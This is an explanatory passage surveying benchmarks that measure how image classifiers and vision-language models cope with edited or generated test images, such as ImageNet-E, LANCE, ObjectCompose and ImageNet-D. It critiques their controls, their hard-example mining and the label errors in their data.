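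This reasoning depends on the edit changing only what it is meant to change. A generator that repaints a background can also alter the animal in front of it, and the methods below differ mainly in how they are designed to prevent this.

### ImageNet-E: a new background around the same object

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-E from photographs with an object mask, which marks the pixels belonging to the labelled object. To change a background, their program adds noise to the whole photograph and then removes it over 50 steps, each of which has four parts.

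1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program uses the prediction to estimate the finished image.
2. The program measures how busy that estimate is and calculates how the pixels would have to change to make it busier or simpler.
3. It removes a little noise while pushing the picture in the chosen direction.
4. It adds a matching amount of noise to the original photograph and copies the object from there into the new picture.

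The last part is a pixel-by-pixel blend,

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o} + (1-M)\odot x^{b}$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $x^{o}$ is the noisy original and $x^{b}$ is the new background. The object therefore always comes from the real photograph. Because the blending happens at every step, the diffusion model can adapt the background to the object's outline, which a single paste at the end wouldn't allow.

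The measure of busyness relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to fine and sharp. It adds up the strength, or amplitude, of all these waves:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum \left|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the transform and $\mathcal{A}$ takes the amplitudes. The total is low for a clear sky and high for a tangle of branches. A weight $\lambda$ of 20 pushes the background towards a higher total, and −20 pushes it towards a lower one. Li and colleagues also tried counting only the fine waves, but this tended to produce noise instead of texture.

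An adversarial version of the edit replaces the Fourier measure with the cross-entropy loss of a separate classifier to make the background as misleading as possible. This loss is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so raising the loss changes the background in ways that lower this probability. The resulting drops in accuracy describe a worst case, since ordinary backgrounds aren't chosen to mislead.

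To resize, move or rotate an object, the program first cuts it out of the photograph, and an inpainting network fills the masked area with plausible scenery. The program then transforms the object and places it in the filled-in scene, and the diffusion model blends the two over 25 steps. Li and colleagues measured the benefit of blending with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Resized images scored 50.64 with simple pasting and 32.59 with blending.

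ImageNet-E covers 373 classes, all of them animals, because animals often appear in nature without messy backgrounds. It has 11 versions of each of its 4,352 source photographs, including a control with no intended edit, for a total of 47,872 images. Li and colleagues report that accuracy drops by an average of 9.23 points with a busier background and 18.34 points when the object takes up only 5% of the pixels. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, such an object covers an area of about 50 by 50, which is small but usually still recognisable to a person.

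The table gives the drops, in percentage points, for four of their classifiers. ViT-B is a transformer. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and its zero-shot version labels an image by choosing the class name that fits it best.

| Change to the photograph | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 4.88 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 5.32 | 3.75 | 11.56 |
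| Busier background | 13.35 | 8.43 | 4.86 | 15.28 |
| Adversarial background | 29.92 | 26.60 | 16.49 | 36.14 |
| Object as large as possible | 2.71 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| Object at 5% of the pixels | 21.26 | 14.51 | 9.47 | 25.31 |
| Object at 5%, in a random place | 26.46 | 18.82 | 12.40 | 28.87 |

As Li and colleagues expected, objects were easier to recognise against simple backgrounds than against busy ones, but even simpler backgrounds lowered accuracy compared with the originals. Across the 14 standard classifiers in the comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points with simpler backgrounds and 8.5 with busier ones. More than half of the loss on busy backgrounds may therefore come from something both edits do, such as removing familiar surroundings or leaving traces of the generator. The 9.23-point drop reflects the overall effect of this kind of repainting, and only part of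 it is due to clutter.

The size results are easier to interpret because enlarging the object involves the same removal and blending as shrinking it, yet lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.71 points. Most of the 21.26-point loss at 5% is therefore probably due to size. Some of it could still come from the inpainting, because a small object leaves most of the inpainted area visible, while a large one hides it. Moving the shrunken object to a random place lowers accuracy by another 5 points.

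Comparing results by class can show what a classifier relies on. ResNet-50 lost as much as 47 points on black widow spiders, which tend to appear against plain backgrounds, but much less on squirrel monkeys, whose photographs are already full of leaves. Such findings can be useful in training. After Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with randomly swapped backgrounds, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 77.5% to 79.0%.

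The method needs a mask for every photograph, and its diffusion model draws people poorly. Li and colleagues also edited 10,919 photographs from 919 classes. The average drops were larger there, at 12.22 points for background edits and 22.21 for size edits, so restricting the benchmark to animals doesn't seem to have exaggerated the effect.

### LANCE: a new caption for the same photograph

The Fourier loss can make a background busier, but it can't specify what to add, such as snow. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses language to choose the edits. A captioning network, BLIP-2, first describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then rewrites one element of the caption: its subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture, for example by changing a photograph to a painting. If the original caption describes a hockey puck on a wooden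 table, the new one might describe a marble table or a busy hockey arena.

Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a smaller open model, to edit captions, using about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A filter discards a new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the label, because such an edit could turn the labelled object into something else. It also discards captions whose new words are near-synonyms of the old ones, because these would hardly change the picture.

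Changing one word of a prompt can make a diffusion model produce a completely different image. To stay close to the photograph, the program first looks for the noise from which Stable Diffusion would recreate it. It does this by running the generation process backwards, a procedure known as inversion. The way back is difficult because of how the model follows text. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the caption $c$ and once with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

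$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\varepsilon_{c} - \varepsilon_{\varnothing})$$

A large $w$ makes the picture follow the caption closely, but it also makes the recreated photograph drift away from the real one. Null-text inversion corrects the drift by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty caption. At each step $k$ it solves

$$\min_{\varnothing_k} \left\lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat{z}_k, \varnothing_k, c) \right\rVert_2^2$$

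where $z_{k-1}$ is the state that the program recorded on the way from photograph to noise, and $S$ is one denoising step from the current state $\hat{z}_k$. When the difference is small at every step, the process ends at a close copy of the photograph.

The program then repeats the generation with the edited caption, using a technique called prompt-to-prompt. The diffusion model's attention maps control which parts of the picture each word affects and how the parts relate to each other. Prompt-to-prompt keeps the layout similar by reusing the original picture's maps for some of the generation steps. Changing the background or weather requires reusing them for fewer steps, so these larger edits are more likely to change the rest of the photograph too.

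LANCE tries several settings and uses CLIP to select the results. CLIP turns an image into a vector $E_I$ and a text into a vector $E_T$, with similar vectors for images and texts that match. The direction filter compares the change in the image, from $x$ to $x'$, with the change in the caption, from $c$ to $c'$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\left(E_I(x') - E_I(x)\right)\cdot\left(E_T(c') - E_T(c)\right)}{\left\lVert E_I(x') - E_I(x)\right\rVert\,\left\lVert E_T(c') - E_T(c)\right\rVert}$$

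If the caption changes from wood to marble but the picture mainly gets darker, the two changes point in different directions, so the image should fail. The image must also match the new caption better than the old one. A small unwanted change can still pass because it barely alters the direction of the overall image change.

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, for which classifiers rely heavily on an object's surroundings. They produced a total of 781 edited images from the 50 validation photographs in each class. In a small study, people judged 95% of the labels still plausible after editing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

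| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed without an edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |

Accuracy drops by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. With 781 images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the results are a weak basis for ranking the classifiers. The choice of classes also makes the drops likely to be larger than on ImageNet as a whole. For CLIP, replacing a random word caused most of the drop that the fine-tuned language model's edits caused, while for ConvNeXt only the targeted edits lowered accuracy.

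The reported drop in accuracy also doesn't pair each edited image with its original. Prabhu and colleagues average accuracy over all the edited images and subtract the average over all the photographs, so a photograph with several successful edits counts more often in the first average than in the second. Their other measure is paired, and records how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label changes between a photograph and its edited version. By this measure, background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes in the type of picture. They also used it to find specific weaknesses, such as ResNet-50's sensitivity to the background colour behind howler monkeys.

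### What a reconstruction control can rule out

Both benchmarks include a reconstruction control, which passes a photograph through the generator with no intended edit. In LANCE, ResNet-50 scored the same on the reconstructed images as on the originals, and no classifier lost more than 0.4 points. In ImageNet-E, the 14 standard classifiers lost between 0.7 and 2.1 points on the reconstructed images, and zero-shot CLIP lost 4.88. The generator alone accounts for almost a third of zero-shot CLIP's 15.28-point drop on busy backgrounds, compared with about 15% of ResNet-50's drop.

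In LANCE, accuracy did not fall when photographs were reconstructed without an edit. Reconstructed photographs go through the same inversion and generation as edited ones, so this is good evidence that the process did not cause the results by blurring fur or distorting faces enough to confuse a classifier.

The control set, reconstructed under the original captions, can't reveal side effects that appear only when the caption changes. Null-text inversion adjusts the process to reproduce the photograph under its original caption, so it should produce a close copy. Under a new caption, that adjustment doesn't guarantee that the rest of the photograph will stay the same. Prabhu and colleagues found several such side effects. When they changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Background edits scored lowest for success in their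 human study, at 3.3 out of 5, partly because some changed the wrong region.

In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing the background also damages the object. They used LANCE to change the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs, then masked the background in both the original and edited images, leaving only the object visible. Every classifier they tested was much less accurate on the objects from the edited images. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to LANCE's new backgrounds therefore comes from changes to the object.

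ImageNet-E mostly avoids this problem for backgrounds because it copies the object from the original image at every step. However, its control adds and removes noise without steering the background in any direction, so it can't be used to test whether the steering itself leaves artefacts.

A stronger control would make an equally large edit that shouldn't change the classifier's prediction. Xiao and colleagues did this in ImageNet-9 by placing some cut-out objects on backgrounds from other images of the same class.

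### ObjectCompose: prompted and optimised backgrounds

ObjectCompose replaces the background of a photograph and keeps the object. A network outlines the object from its class name, so masks don't have to be made by hand. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion then fills in everything around the object according to a text prompt. The prompt can be the class name alone, BLIP-2's caption of the original photograph, or a request for a coloured or textured background.

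The background can also come from optimisation, which adjusts the prompt embedding and the partly denoised image over 30 rounds to increase ResNet-50's cross-entropy loss. ImageNet-E's adversarial edit has the same aim, but this method can change the background's content more freely.

Malik and colleagues began with 30,000 validation photographs that a group of seven classifiers usually recognised. They removed photographs without a clear boundary between object and background, then kept 5,505 with accurate masks. To compare methods, they applied each to the same 1,000 photographs and tested the same seven classifiers.

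| Images | Average accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 97.7% | – |
| ImageNet-E, busier background | 95.2% | 2.5 |
| LANCE, new background | 85.4% | 12.3 |
| ObjectCompose, class name | 94.7% | 3.0 |
| ObjectCompose, original caption | 91.1% | 6.6 |
| ObjectCompose, colour | 83.4% | 14.3 |
| ObjectCompose, texture | 81.6% | 16.2 |
| ObjectCompose, optimised | 21.7% | 76.1 |

The class-name prompt comes close to the stronger control because it makes the generator repaint the whole background without specifying anything unusual. The drop with this prompt is 3.0 points. The drop with textured backgrounds is 16.2 points, and the 13-point difference is better evidence of an effect of texture than the full drop.

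But including the class name in the generator's prompt can also help the classifier, because the generator may add scenery that fits the label or another copy of the object. For seven versions of zero-shot CLIP, accuracy rose from 77.4% on the original images to 81.6% on images with class-name backgrounds. Malik and colleagues suggest this is because the generator uses CLIP's text network. The added scenery and objects could hide any loss of accuracy caused by the repainting.

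The selection of photographs affects all the drops in the table. The classifiers got nearly all the originals right, so edits could lower their accuracy much more than raise it. The figures for colour and texture come from the most harmful of several prompts. The optimised backgrounds targeted ResNet-50, which scored only 2.0% on them, while the other six classifiers scored between 14% and 32%. ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds lowered accuracy by just 2.5 points on these images, compared with 9.23 in the original paper, although the classifiers also differed. An accuracy drop therefore depends on the photographs and classifiers as well as the edit.

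### Instruction-based editors and vision-language models

Newer image editors can follow a plain instruction, such as "add a crumpled white cloth to the left side of the table", without needing a mask, caption or inversion. Benchmark builders have used them mainly to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how such models handle difficult scenes that a robot might encounter. Of its 7,183 examples, 2,596 come from edits with Gemini-3-Pro-Image or Qwen-Image-Edit. The rest are existing or newly collected images that already show the difficulty. Each edit changes the material, viewpoint, lighting or geometry of a scene, for instance by adding glare or clutter, and the instruction lists what must stay the same. To protect an object, the researchers sometimes draw a red rectangle around it and instruct the editing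 model to leave the contents unchanged and remove the rectangle from the final image.

People checked that every edited image showed the intended change and that the answer was correct. When the target had moved or changed shape, they marked its position again. The next table compares accuracy on the same scenes and questions before and after editing.

| Model family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
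| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

Qwen3.6 lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate on the edited images, about 3 points ahead of Qwen3.5. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 lost almost nothing because they got so little right to begin with, so their small drops aren't a sign of robustness. The "before" images didn't pass through an editor, so the drops may partly reflect artefacts from the editing. Wu and colleagues list such artefacts as a limitation and say edited images can't fully replace natural ones.

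Other benchmarks also compare two versions of an image but, unlike those that use nuisance shifts, make edits that should change the answer. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models can estimate how far a task has progressed. It uses Qwen-Image-Edit to alter pictures so that they no longer fit the task instructions, and the correct response is then that the question has no answer.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) asks a model to answer a question and explain its answer, then edits the visual details that the explanation cites. If the model relied on those details, its answer should respond to the edit. The results were nearly the same whether FLUX.1 Kontext Max or Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a language model to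 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The grader has to treat every edit as successful, so an undetected failed edit could count against the model under test.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses edited images that contradict what a model has learned. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated pictures of 91 kinds of animal and then added a leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. For another task, Gemini and GPT-4o changed the logos on cars and shoes. Code produced the images for the other five topics, such as flags and chessboards.

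Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered images and counted the legs of the three-legged birds correctly only 1.01% of the time. About three quarters of all answers matched the familiar but wrong fact, such as two legs for a bird. Random errors would be more scattered, so this pattern suggests that the models answered from memory.

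The edits in *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) include replacing a laboratory microscope with a toaster and giving a ceramic mug a furry surface. FLUX.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image made the pictures, and most of the base images are generated too. The main set has 600 images and 1,000 questions. Six models, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had average scores between 17.8% and 31.3%, though newer models have since appeared.

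Two features of the benchmark's design lower these scores. It includes only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, and in two of its four categories a model must answer four yes-or-no questions correctly to get credit for one case. Random guessing would succeed in 6.25% of those cases. In the category with unexpected objects, the six models scored between 0% and 10%, and several did worse than chance.

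Instruction-based editors can redraw parts of a picture that should stay the same. To prevent this when repairing a flawed image, Lan and colleagues give the editor only a small crop around the flaw, then blend the edited crop back into the picture. The rest of the image can't change because the editor never receives it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used a more careful control than raw photographs. They used Gemini to produce both the normal and the edited images, so both sets share its general style. For the normal images, Gemini either regenerated existing images without changing the relevant detail or generated new ones from scratch. Two people labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and an image stayed in the set only if both chose that answer and found the quality good enough.

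Of the 936 edited images, 510 passed. The acceptance rate was about 90% for changes of colour or shape and 36% for changes to the number of legs. Some of the rejected images were only blurred or ambiguous, but the low rate for legs shows that the instruction cannot safely be used as the label.

Even with these precautions, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy fell from 83.2% on normal spatial arrangements to 41.2% on edited ones. On the direction an object faces, it fell from 93.3% to 45.9%. The second gap is harder to interpret because every edited object faces up or down and no normal one does, so the model may be worse at those two answers.

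Wang and colleagues then showed the models 16 solved examples before each question. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, this raised accuracy by 27.2 points on the edited images and by 2.9 on the normal ones. The test images hadn't changed, so many of the earlier mistakes can't have been due to edits that were impossible to make out.

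## Generating new test images and keeping the ones models get wrong

Editing starts from a photograph, so a benchmark builder who wants to test whether models recognize a bench in a swimming pool first needs a suitable picture of a bench. A text-to-image model can generate the whole scene from a prompt. The prompt can combine any object with any background, texture or material that has a name, including combinations that nobody has photographed.

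Other sources of unusual pictures are more limited. Zhang and colleagues point out that ObjectNet needed 5,982 workers to take its photographs. Sets gathered from the web can contain only what people have already posted. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) searched the web for plates in various settings and often got pictures that lacked either the plate or the setting.

A picture generated from a prompt has no original to compare it with, which makes a classifier's errors harder to explain. If the classifier mislabels a bench in a pool, the pool may have caused the error, but the generated bench may also look unlike the benches in the classifier's training photographs.

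### Textual inversion and the empty plates

Vendrow and colleagues found a clear case of this problem. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for photos of a plate in the grass, a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates. It failed mostly because the plates were empty, not because they were in grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion rarely drew food on a plate, even when the prompt didn't mention grass.

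Their remedy was textual inversion, a method that teaches a diffusion model a new "word" from example pictures. The model turns each word of a prompt into a vector, so a new word only requires a new vector. For each ImageNet class $c$, the program searches for

$$v_c = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\varepsilon,t}\left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\bigl(x_t, t, p(v)\bigr)\right\rVert_2^2$$

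where $x_0$ is a training photograph of the class, $x_t$ is the same photograph with noise $\varepsilon$ mixed in, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. The prompt $p(v)$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a …" with the vector $v$ in place of the class name. This is the objective that trains a diffusion model in the first place, except that the network's weights stay frozen and only $v$ changes. After 3,000 steps per class, Vendrow and colleagues had 1,000 new words, which they released as ImageNet*.

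In images generated with the learned word for "plate", ResNet-50 recognised 90% of the plates when the prompt was plain, 75% when it asked for plates in the grass, and only 6% when it asked for empty plates. The researchers then photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the results also suggested that emptiness caused the errors.

The 15-point drop for grass comes from comparing two sets of generated pictures, so artefacts common to both largely cancel out, as in ImageNet-9. Vendrow and colleagues used the same comparison for a benchmark of 23 nuisance shifts, including snow, dusk, new colours and pencil sketches. They found that some shifts cause similar drops on average but affect good and bad classifiers differently. Networks that were more accurate on plain generated images were also more accurate on objects in water, but their advantage was much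 smaller on objects in studio lighting.

CLIP filters the images before any classifier is tested on them. It rejects a picture if its match with the class name would rank in the worst fifth of real validation photographs of that class, and a second threshold checks that the shift is present. Under the plain prompt, 92.6% of pictures pass, compared with 48.3% of those in the rain and 29.9% of those with a person next to the object. In a study with paid online workers, filtering made both the object and the shift easier to find. However, the filter may also discard difficult but valid pictures, which would make the benchmark understate the drops in accuracy.

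### How Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D

To build ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues instead kept pictures that CLIP and other networks misclassified. In 2022, Rusak and colleagues introduced an unrelated collection of paintings, sketches and other images under the same name.

They started with the 113 classes that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, and took 547 words for backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts. They then paired every class with every word and turned the resulting 61,811 combinations into prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

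| Nuisance | Words | Prompt template | Example | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A [category] in the [background] | A backpack in the wheat field | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A [texture] [category] | A knitted backpack | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A [category] made of [material] | A backpack made of leather | 573 |

The next step was hard-example mining, which here meant keeping only the images that four surrogate models all mislabeled. The surrogates stood in for the classifiers that people would later test. Three were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14 with larger input images, and ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50.

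Graduate students and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the remaining images. Ten workers judged each image, answering whether they could recognise the object and whether they could use it as that object. The second question allows for a chair of a strange shape or material that someone could still sit on. Each batch of up to 20 images included an easy example, a picture of a different object and repeated images, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the benchmark.

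The finished ImageNet-D set has 4,835 images. For a separate training experiment, the group used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, so ImageNet-D contains at most about 4% of the generated images. Background images make up 78% of ImageNet-D, so they largely determine the overall score.

### The reported drops

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the accuracy of six of them in percent.

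| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D | Drop from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.77 | 27.19 | 10.28 | 52.49 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.64 | 55.02 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 32.70 | 9.27 | 59.40 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.96 | 40.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 43.67 | 21.61 | 42.45 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 | 46.05 |

These drops are much larger than most of those from edited photographs. Zhang and colleagues also note that models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-D, even though ObjectNet changes several things at once and each ImageNet-D prompt changes only one. They take the results as evidence that ImageNet-D tests robustness effectively. But ObjectNet's builders, unlike ImageNet-D's, didn't remove the pictures that classifiers recognised.

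### How much of the drop comes from selection

The full set of generated images, before any filtering for model errors, was easy for CLIP ViT-L/14. It recognised 95.79% of the objects on new backgrounds, 94.02% of those with new textures and 93.75% of those in new materials, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. Part of the gap may arise because the generated images are simpler, since a short prompt usually names just one object, while many ImageNet photographs show several.

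Before mining, CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised a larger share of the generated images than of the photographs. But because it was one of the surrogates, ImageNet-D contains only images it gets wrong, so its accuracy would drop by 74.64 points from ImageNet.

The best evidence about networks that weren't used in the screening comes from a control that Zhang and colleagues ran. They applied the same four surrogates to ImageNet photographs, without changing the background, texture or material, and kept the shared failures.

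| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet after mining | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

Mining unchanged photographs lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by almost 57 points, more than the 46 it lost on ImageNet-D. The two vision-language models, LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, also did worse on the mined photographs. Since selection alone can produce a larger drop, the 46-point drop can't be attributed to ImageNet-D's new backgrounds and materials.

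What the score measures is a conditional probability,

$$P(\text{model is right} \mid \text{all four surrogates are wrong})$$

among generated pictures that people accepted. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 valid pictures of backpacks and the surrogates all fail on 50 of them. A new classifier that recognises 11 of those 50 scores 22%. If it also recognises the other 950, its accuracy on the full set is 96.1%. Both numbers are correct, but only the second describes how well it copes with backpacks in unusual places.

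To isolate the effect of a wheat field, a researcher would compare accuracy on all the images of backpacks in wheat fields with accuracy on backpacks generated from a plain prompt, as Vendrow and colleagues did with their plates. Zhang and colleagues report no set made from plain prompts, and they report accuracy before mining only for CLIP ViT-L/14. That network's error rate was about two points higher for textures and materials than for backgrounds, and some of the difference may come from images in which the generator rendered the object badly.

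A ResNet-50 was one of the surrogate models used to select ImageNet-D's images, so it should score zero on them. Yet a ResNet-50 scores 10.22% as the baseline in a comparison of training methods, where four kinds of data augmentation failed to raise accuracy. The supplement by Zhang and colleagues gives the scores of all 25 tested models but has no row for an ordinary ResNet-50 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The baseline may have been a separately trained copy, since two such copies make somewhat different mistakes, or the group may have prepared the images differently for the two experiments. The baseline's score falls between ResNet-34's 9.68% and ResNet-101's 12.64%, as one would expect of a network that took no part in the selection.

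### Do shared failures reveal a common weakness?

Zhang and colleagues defend mining by arguing that the failures transfer to other models. An ideal hard test would contain images that every model gets wrong, but future models can't be tested yet, so they used known models as surrogates. To check whether this works, they built test sets with between one and eight surrogates and ran CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 on each. Accuracy fell with each increase in the number of surrogates, but more slowly after the fourth.

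CLIP ViT-B/16 got only 22% of the mined pictures right. If different networks made unrelated mistakes, a new network would do about as well on these pictures as on the rest. This is evidence that the pictures are difficult for many classifiers, not just the four networks, so developers can use them to study shared weaknesses. Failures transfer in the same way in the control on ordinary ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues count this in their favour, since generated pictures expose common failures about as well as photographs do and cost less to collect.

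However, models also appear to fail together when a label is wrong. If a picture of a ladle is labelled "spatula", every good classifier will disagree with the label, and the screen will keep the picture. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on the ImageNet validation set, which people have relabelled since its release. By the newest human labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. When Guo applied ImageNet-D's four-model rule to the whole set, it kept 10.8% of the photographs, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label.

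The formula behind this is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors, $\pi$ is their share in the whole set, $c$ is the fraction of wrongly labelled images that survive and $f$ is the fraction of all images that survive. Guo's figures imply that about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs got through the screen, compared with about 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

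Stricter screening raises the share of mislabelled images among those that survive. Guo tested 103 classifiers and found that this share rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the fraction of images that survive halves. Of the images that 66 supervised classifiers all got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the images a benchmark builder wants.

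Label errors affect the 11.09% that CLIP ViT-B/16 scored on mined ImageNet. If 41.4% of those photographs had wrong labels and the model never predicted those labels, its accuracy on the rest would be about 19%. That is much closer to its 21.9% on ImageNet-D but still lower, so the conclusion about selection holds. The estimate is rough because Guo used all 1,000 classes, and the mined set that Zhang and colleagues tested may have covered fewer.

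Guo's 41.4% doesn't apply to ImageNet-D, whose images people checked after the screen. Such checks vary in effectiveness. ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified and that people then approved, and Guo's audit found that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard also collects images that multiple models get wrong. Its builders removed thousands of doubtful images, but 32% of the photographs it took from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting those labels moved the ten best models by at most two places, so a benchmark with many wrong labels can still produce a fairly stable ranking.

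### Models related to the surrogates

The choice of surrogates can also put some models at a disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers used one language model to filter a test set and then ranked others on it. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter usually fell several places.

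ImageNet-D may have a similar bias, because three of its four surrogates are versions of CLIP. The three CLIP networks in the table of drops score between 42.89% and 54.87% on ObjectNet, but between 21.6% and 22.0% on ImageNet-D. Mining may have removed the images on which the best of them had an advantage. However, all scores on ImageNet-D are low, which leaves less room for differences, so this is weak evidence at best.

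LLaVa connects a language model to an image network, CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also one of the surrogates used to screen the images. Its failures on ImageNet-D are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than those of a model with a different image network.

### Choosing between two answers

The scores of LLaVa (49.65%) and MiniGPT-4 (71.96%), two early open vision-language models released in 2023, come from a much easier test than ResNet-101's 12.64%. An ordinary classifier such as ResNet-101 has to pick one class from a long list. Zhang and colleagues gave the vision-language models two options, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 found most likely. They did this because the models' free answers often didn't match any class name.

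Random guessing gets half of such questions right, so LLaVa's 49.65% is no better than chance. On the 573 pictures with new materials it scored 36.28%, well below chance, so it usually chose CLIP's mistake over the correct answer. This makes sense because LLaVa uses the same image network as CLIP.

The format also limits how far a score can fall. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and $k$ is the share it knows, its accuracy is

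$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

MiniGPT-4's 71.96% then corresponds to knowing about 44% of the answers. LLaVa fell 29.67 points, from 79.32% on ImageNet to 49.65%, which is no better than chance. ResNet-101 fell further, by 55.02 points, but still scored well above what guessing from a long list would achieve. Ranking LLaVa and ResNet-101 by their accuracy drops would make LLaVa look more robust.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer format affects accuracy. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on one ImageNet photograph from each of 625 classes. With four options and randomly chosen wrong answers, it scored 99.62%. When the wrong answers were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one, it scored 90.66%. With all 1,000 class names in the prompt, it scored 74.69%.

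Multiple choice also hides differences between models. In the next table, from the supplement by Kisel and colleagues, the four options include the original label, the corrected label if it differs, and easily confused alternatives.

| Model | Four options | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.17% | 42.56% |
| InternVL3.5 | 85.89% | 63.68% |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.32% | 64.16% |
| GPT-4o | 88.31% | 74.69% |

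The gap between the best and worst models is 6 points with four options and 32 points with the full list. Early models couldn't take in a list that long. Newer ones can, but they sometimes name something that isn't on it, as LLaVA-OneVision did for 26.8% of images in a larger test. Kisel and colleagues convert such replies to vectors and choose the class name with the nearest vector. This method raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.40% to 52.66% and makes a two-answer test unnecessary.

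### Results since 2024

All the ImageNet-D scores above come from models that are several generations old. In a later tutorial from the software company Voxel51, *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, Sahota (2025) reports a better result for AIMv2, an image network from Apple, than for CLIP. Beating CLIP is easy if the version tested is one of the surrogates, because the benchmark includes only pictures that the surrogates got wrong. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026, so ImageNet-D results don't yet show whether unusual backgrounds and materials still cause them trouble. A useful test would give these models the full list of classes and include the generated pictures that the surrogates got right.

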